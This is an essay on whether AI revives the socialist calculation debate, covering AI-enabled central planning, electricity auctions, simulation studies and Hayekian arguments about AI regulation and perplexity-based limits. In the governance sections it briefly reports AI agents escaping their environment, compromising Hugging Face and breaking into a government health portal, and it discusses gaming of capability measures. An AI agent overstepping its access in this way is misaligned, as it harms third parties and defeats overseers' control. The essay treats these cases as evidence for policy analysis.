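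If a manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership works better than central ownership. A headquarters that owns a café's oven gains no bargaining power from it, because the oven is useless without someone who knows the customers. The manager can no longer run the café independently and so makes less effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

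Now suppose that AI makes the knowledge transferable, so that whoever owns the oven can own the knowledge too. Central ownership then does better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that the headquarters can process. The gain from coordination is λ. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when the headquarters directs that café together with others. The fraction α is what a manager can achieve alone, divided by what the same effort achieves with the headquarters' help.

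One example has three cafés and an α of 0.25. The model divides earnings by the Shapley value, which is the average of what each party adds when the parties join the business one at a time in random order. Each manager joins before the headquarters half the time, last a quarter of the time, and after the headquarters but not last in the remaining quarter. What a manager adds by joining last is the same under either kind of ownership, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

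Let 1 be the value of a manager's extra effort when the headquarters helps with that café alone. A manager who owns the café adds 0.25 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.375 per manager and a total of 1.125 for all three. If the headquarters owns everything, managers add nothing when they arrive before the headquarters. They add λ a quarter of the time, but only in cafés that it can process. If it can process one café (K = 1), the total is λ/4, which exceeds 1.125 only if λ is above 4.5. If it can process two (K = 2), the threshold falls to 2.25. If AI allows it to process all three, the total is 3λ/4 and the threshold is 1.5.

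The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may do better even when λ is below the threshold, because it also encourages the headquarters to invest more, which the formula leaves out. However, the comparison counts the gain from coordination only under central ownership. It leaves out any gain from independent cafés coordinating through contracts or prices, although Hayek thought prices served to coordinate independent firms.

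The model addresses two of the four obstacles, computing (through K) and collecting facts (by making knowledge transferable). It is less helpful on honesty, because a manager who expects headquarters to record her methods and then take over her decisions has a good reason to withhold some of those methods. More importantly, the model is about who should own assets within a market economy, so it gives a reason to expect larger chains, but not to think that one owner could run everything without markets.

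Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could favour local decisions even with powerful AI. Models may do badly in rare situations that leave little data. Signals take time to travel, which is why rovers on Mars must act for themselves. Laws may require a human decision, or people may want one. And if AI can give local managers the information headquarters has, small firms may gain.

### The retail evidence

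Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from American shops. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Businesses with a single shop accounted for about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 but a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 per cent.

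These figures fit the model, but they also fit several other explanations, such as cheaper transport or the bargaining power of big buyers. Most of the change happened before modern AI. Market shares also don't measure who makes decisions inside a chain, and there are only a few case studies of that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not continue, and they mention an experiment in which Anthropic put an AI in charge of a small shop that failed to make a profit.

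### Data that trade produces

In August 2026, Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu suggested that AI might make a planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) includes the extract in which he makes this argument, which covers both computation and the collection of facts. An AI could gather prices from vast numbers of transactions, and it might eventually do without prices by predicting directly what people want and what each producer's costs are.

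Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is sceptical of using AI to plan an economy, though he is sometimes presented as an ally of the planners. Writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, he called "AI socialism" a superficial critique of Hayek. He doubted that AI could collect the kind of knowledge that never enters into statistics, and he feared what a central authority would do with it. He pointed out that Stalin had enough information about Ukrainian grain in the early 1930s and used it to take as much as he could while millions starved. Acemoglu does think AI undermines Hayek's argument in another way, because a few large companies are centralising information within the market. He proposes regulation to keep the economy decentralised.

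The economist Craig Pirrong replied to Sandbu in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, on his blog Streetwise Professor. He argued that price data exist only because people trade, and that if an AI allocates resources, the transactions it was supposed to learn from will never take place.

This is a strong objection to a planner who abolishes trade entirely. It is weaker against Lange, who kept the market for consumer goods, so his planners would still see what people bought. The difficulty would be greatest for machines and materials, as in Mises's 1920 argument. A planner could use the last market prices for a while, but they would become less useful each year as technology changed.

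In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly that AI cannot predict some outcomes, however good it is, because nobody has adequate data. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes his main example, a challenge in which 160 teams used years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. By Sunstein's account, the models did only slightly better than chance.

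But planners rarely need to predict what will happen to a particular family. A shoe planner needs to know how many pairs of each size a city will buy, and errors about individuals largely cancel out, as they do for Weaver's life insurers. Sunstein is more persuasive about outcomes that depend on people influencing one another. He argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, and a planner deciding which new singers to record would have had the same trouble. He concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might manage it. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly holds that neither Mises nor Hayek showed conclusively that planning is impossible in principle. In practice, planners would still need a way to get the facts.

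### Electricity auctions

Computers already set the production schedule in one industry, electricity. Pirrong notes that over the past 30 years, electricity systems around the world have adopted something close to Lange and Lerner's scheme. In parts of the United States, generators send a central operator their offers to supply power, and buyers send their bids. These offers and bids vary by place and by hour, and sometimes every five minutes. An algorithm works out which power stations should run, and the operator revises the schedule as conditions change.

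Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts for an hour. Station A offers 60 at $20 each, station B offers 50 at $30 and station C offers 40 at $50. The algorithm takes 60 from A and 40 from B. In the usual design, both receive the price of the most expensive offer needed, which is $30. If B's fuel becomes more expensive, its owner raises the offer and the algorithm adjusts, without the operator having to find out why the offer rose.

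The auction solves the computing problem, but it relies on facts from power station owners, who can profit by misreporting them. If one company owns both A and B, and the offers above are its true costs, it makes a profit of $600 by offering everything. If it pretends that B can supply only 30 megawatts, the operator needs 10 from C, the price rises to $50, and the company's profit rises to $2,400. The algorithm therefore does not solve Hurwicz's problem of misreporting, and the main protections against it are competition and regulators who watch for missing capacity.

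AI could help regulators check a station's reports against its fuel deliveries or repair records. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, warns that people also learn to game whatever a planner measures. For example, if planners allocated fuel according to how busy machines appeared, managers would keep machines running for no purpose.

Electricity is also an unusually easy case, because a megawatt from one station is much like a megawatt from another at the same place and time. Hayek's hardest examples were ships and heavy machinery, most of which are one of a kind. The auction shows that central computation and decentralised bidding can work together, a combination that neither side in the old debate expected to be so useful. It doesn't show how a planner would manage without the bids.

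### Facts that do not exist yet

Even honest and complete reports would cover only what people already know. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and people came to want it partly because it existed. Zou argues more generally that AI can predict without discovering anything, and that simulated prices do not result from people risking their own property.

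AI is now solving mathematical problems that had defeated researchers for decades, which makes it difficult to maintain, as some critics do, that AI can only repeat patterns in past data. The Dutch pension investor APG acknowledges this in *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). But while a computer can check a proof, the only way to check a new product is to offer it to customers. APG therefore asks who would choose which ideas to test and which failures to abandon. In a market, millions of firms, investors and customers make those choices separately.

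In reply, Cockshott and Cottrell propose reserving part of society's labour for experiments and dividing the budget between two or more agencies, so that an inventor rejected by one could try another. This is a sensible reply to the claim that only capitalists can innovate, since Morita was a senior executive overruling his own company. But Sony did not need permission from its competitors or from a public agency. Two agencies would give an unpopular idea more chances than one, but far fewer than thousands of investors would. A planned economy would also need a way to decide when the agencies themselves had failed.

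Planners also have to decide what to aim for. Lange's example was growth in national income. More recent socialists find a single target too crude. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* discusses Aaron Benanav's proposal for a "multi-criterial economy", which would pursue several goals at once. That may be a better aim, but planners cannot work out from data alone how much pollution is worth accepting for more housing.

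### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero tested a planner against two kinds of market in a computer simulation in June 2026. Each simulated economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculated what every sector needed from the others, and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms responded to prices that rose and fell over ten rounds. The second market, a "meta-market", had smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, and combined the scores using 25 sets of weights.

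| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner beat the meta-market in all fifteen economies under every set of weights, and beat both markets in 100 additional economies. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary market and 67 per cent for the meta-market.

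Fernández Salguero acknowledges several reasons why the planner won so easily. The program assigned firms to sectors at random and let no new firms enter, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, while the planner could supply every sector. The planner also knew the production network and the capacity of each industry, and its rule for essential goods closely matched one of the scores. The program simply set the planner's rights violations to zero. Four of the five types of economy in the second test had already appeared in the first.

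The simulation also included an experiment on honesty, in which people did not benefit from exaggerating their needs and audits caught 91 per cent of the lies. But the auditors had an independent estimate of everyone's true needs that nobody could tamper with, and the experiment did not let people search for lies that would benefit them more.

The title refers to polycentric planning, in which many local bodies share decisions with a central one, but Fernández Salguero admits that the simulation has a single central planner. Innovation appears only as a penalty in the score, so neither the planner nor the firms can invent anything. He recommends a new version in which planners and firms face the same technology, firms can enter empty sectors, both sides can innovate, and an independent team designs some of the test economies after the rules are fixed.

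## Whether AI should be governed or built centrally

Proposals to regulate AI are usually much more modest than proposals to plan an economy, but critics often use the same argument against them. In September 2026, Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, published *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* in City Journal, comparing the debate over AI alignment to the old calculation debate. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Thierer believes fears about alignment are drawing politicians towards the planner's mentality that Hayek opposed. His examples include bans on further development, compulsory "kill switches", public ownership of shares in AI companies, and licences like those for new medicines.

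Dickinson (2026) gives a longer legal version of the argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He applies Hayek's point about the circumstances of time and place to lawmakers, who cannot gather the local and changing facts that detailed rules require. An agency writing such rules for AI in hospitals, for instance, would have to anticipate uses that doctors have not yet tried and mistakes that no system has yet made.

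A wrong guess does more damage once it is law, because American agencies must follow so many procedures to change a rule that they often leave outdated ones in place. Lawyers call this ossification. Dickinson adds that early rules can lock in early designs, and that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

Thierer emphasizes values. He asks "Aligned with whose values?" and argues that no one could compute an answer. In his view, people who treat alignment as a technical problem will impose their own preferences on everyone else. This premise seems weaker than the others, because much of alignment does not depend on disputed values. People who disagree about religion or taxes can agree that an AI agent shouldn't break into a hospital's computers.

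### Courts instead of regulators

Dickinson would rely mostly on existing laws. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, that person can sue for defamation, and a trader who uses a faked video to cheat customers has committed fraud. Judges decide such cases one at a time, with facts from the people involved, so nobody has to foresee them. He accepts that legislatures must sometimes change the law, but thinks the changes should be rare, modest and general. Thierer took a similar position in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, arguing that people should be free to try new technologies by default and deal with most problems as they arise.

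A recent example from California supports their worry about detailed rules. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, which places special duties on companies whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that computing power was an attractive measure at the time because regulators could track who was using large amounts of it, and because it roughly predicted how capable a model would be.

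Better algorithms soon weakened that link. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold, including some of the most advanced. He said a rule based on this number alone had missed a serious incident at another company, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high. The company expects the change to affect it more than most other developers, though a follower of Dickinson might answer that a large company can more easily afford the cost than a new one.

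### The safety rules that Hayek accepted

California's experience is a reason not to fix a number in a statute, but Hayek accepted some safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that governments could ban poisonous substances, require special precautions in their use or limit working hours without undermining competition. He thought the only question was whether the benefits exceeded the social costs. He distinguished general rules from commands, and Dickinson quotes his later requirement that rules apply equally to whole classes of people and to an unknown number of cases. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), a personal essay, concludes that Hayek's argument may not justify coercing a particular AI company but can justify public rules that apply to all AI companies.

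By this test, a law requiring anyone whose software breaks into someone else's computer to tell that person is a general rule, while an order for one company to hand over its next model is a command. A rule for the most advanced AI models falls somewhere in between, because legislators can name nearly every company it will affect.

Hayek also accepted in 1944 that prices cannot deal with factory smoke or some effects of deforestation. Some AI risks are externalities of this kind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers and had no say in how OpenAI ran the agents. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its development work.

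Dickinson's approach is to let victims sue. If companies expect to pay for the damage they cause, they will take more care, and no regulator has to tell them how. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion considers a project that would earn $1 billion and has one chance in 1,000 of doing $10 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its average loss is only $100 million, and the project looks profitable to it. Compulsory insurance would reduce this gap only as far as insurers could pay.

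Courts also need a first case to learn from, which was tolerable with lifts because engineers and judges could respond after an accident. If the first serious failure of an AI system were an epidemic or a permanent loss of human control, there might be no chance to correct the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

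A regulation sceptic can reply that nobody knows how likely such a disaster is, and that fear of catastrophe can justify almost any new power. Governments may be slow to give those powers back, so regulation can also be an irreversible mistake. These are good reasons to prefer narrow powers that expire, but not to assume that the danger is small, because an unknown probability could still be high.

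Some people who worry about AI accept part of the criticism. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) says she read Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* after Thierer recommended it, and found that its contrast between dynamism and stasis explained the quarrels over AI safety surprisingly well.

### Facts that only a company has

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on public health insurance. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that it reached both public and non-public files. The harm seems to have been limited, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But OpenAI took months to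 disclose the break-in, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reported that Albanese was angry about the delay.

This is a weak point in any system that relies on courts, since nobody can sue over a break-in they don't know about. It also doesn't fit Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge well, because one company had the facts and could easily have shared them. The difficulty was getting the company to report, which is closer to Hurwicz's problem than to Hayek's. A legal duty to disclose such incidents would address it without requiring anyone to predict how AI will develop.

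Dickinson's readers could answer that the duty need not mention AI. A general law on computer break-ins could require whoever caused one to report it. That would cover this case, but not a company's dangerous internal test result that harmed no one outside. Sceptics can also point out that a report is useful only if someone acts on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

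Disclosing what a company knows about its own models is harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens in AI companies. It proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power.

Outside inspectors can learn more, but they may not be able to share what they learn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers advance. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's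 own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Disclosure can give a regulator the company's knowledge, but the company itself knows little about some questions.

### Turning the argument on the builders

The companies that build AI are also a kind of central authority. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which cites Hayek and Polanyi against the company's larger rivals. It argues that any attempt to gather people's tacit and local knowledge into one central intelligence will run into the same trouble as central planning. A chef keeps learning in the kitchen, so a copy of what the chef knows is soon out of date.

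Thinking Machines accepts that a machine can make progress alone in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and no one has local knowledge that others lack. For most other work, the company wants organisations to train and own models that reflect their particular knowledge. It cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production lines in 2014 so that people would keep developing skills they could teach the machines.

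Whether centrally built AI resembles central planning depends on who makes the decisions. A planning board decides what each shop will stock, so it has to know if a shop's freezer is broken. A company that sells the same AI model to a million shops does not need to know this, because each shopkeeper can tell the model about her freezer and decide whether to follow its advice, much as she might use a textbook that other shops also own. Hayek's argument applies with more force if the model runs the shops itself.

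Thinking Machines replies that a user's instructions change only a model's surface behaviour. It says that users who want to change the model's deeper habits must be able to alter its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The company makes tools for customising models, so it has an interest in this claim, and it gives no measurements to support it.

The argument about dispersed knowledge also extends to values. People learn what is worth doing partly from their own work and circumstances, so ethical knowledge is dispersed too. A nurse may know that one patient wants the full truth at once and another wants to hear it slowly, which no general code of conduct includes. Thinking Machines points out that each large AI company uses its last model to produce training material for the next one and to judge its answers. Each model therefore inherits the tastes of the one before, and every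 customer gets the same character. Even without regulation, the staff of a few companies have to answer Thierer's question about whose values count.

But if every owner can change a model's values, criminals can too, and they could train it to help with poisons or break-ins. Thinking Machines concedes that owners could use this control to do harm, and hopes that research will make models safer without taking them away from their owners. Until then, AI that many people build and own would still need some common rules, probably like those Hayek accepted for poisons.

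Central control of AI could also affect politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model shows how AI could favour larger firms, warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. Hayek argued in 1944 that whoever controls all economic activity controls the means to everyone's other aims. Thinking Machines says that governments and companies now have a reason to look after people because they depend on people's work for their taxes and profits. That reason would be weaker if AI did most of the valuable work.

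Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* finds the same tension in the views of Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI. Ball associates classical liberalism with AI that performs the core functions of the state, but also worries that this would be a "top-down project to remake the world". According to the article, it obviously would be. For now, though, several companies compete to build advanced AI and customers can leave any of them, so none is in the position of Lange's board.

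### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit their own progress on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Companies would set limits on how far it could exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

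The two men suggested perplexity as a shared measure, about a week after Pachocki (2026) recommended it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives a probability of 1/2 to one correct word and 1/8 to the next, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

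A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for things such as solving problems and writing working code. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity does not reflect this second stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

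| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Applying Hayek's Nobel lecture to this dispute is an interpretation, not an argument that either company makes. Perplexity resembles total spending in his example of unemployment. Experts can measure it, it tends to move with what they care about, and its precision may lead them to neglect what they measure less well. But Pachocki did not pretend to know more than he did. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he named himself,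 including the one in the table. Hayek's criticism would be fairer against a government that wrote a single perplexity score into law.

Hayek's distinction between predicting events and predicting patterns also applies here. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki forecasts that further "transformative capabilities" will come at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. This pattern prediction might justify a halt before models reach that range, but it gives little help in deciding which safeguards to build.

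Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the score. Kaplan argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary writing is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

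Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents.

A poor measure may still be good enough for a crude purpose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could slow progress by up to half. Larsen and colleagues would welcome that, but they warn that companies would keep finding better training methods during the slowdown and could use them all at once when it ended.

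Kaplan also wants to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the figures. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these measures at once, but somebody would still have to decide which combination of scores is too dangerous.

### What each kind of rule requires someone to know

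Rules for AI differ greatly in how much they ask of a central authority. The table lists four, starting with the most demanding.

| Rule | What the authority has to know |
|---|---|
| Licensing | whether each new model is safe enough, before the public uses it |
| A pause or limit | when to stop, when to restart, and whether every company has complied |
| Incident reporting | which kinds of event companies should report |
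| Liability | what happened in one case, and who should have prevented it |

Licensing is easier if the authority tests only for a few specific dangers, such as a model helping people make a pathogen. Much of the knowledge needed for such tests is scientific, and Hayek conceded that experts may be best placed to hold it. The authority would need much greater foresight to certify a model as safe for every use, and Dickinson rightly says no agency has that kind of foresight.

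A pause that applies to everyone does not require officials to tell safe models from dangerous ones, but it is hard to enforce. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a slowdown in which companies move computing power away from research on new capabilities. Each company would keep a database of every task its AI chips perform. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. They admit that simple records would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Officials would also have to decide which research counts as work on capabilities, and a company would know far more than the officials about the purpose of its experiments.

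With incident reporting, the company already has the facts, and the authority only has to describe which incidents it wants reported. If the description is too broad, trivial reports will bury the important ones, but officials can see this happening and narrow the description. Liability needs even less central knowledge, because victims bring the cases and different courts decide them, but it takes effect last, after the harm is done. Of these four rules, only licences and pauses can prevent the first disaster, and they require the authority to know the most.
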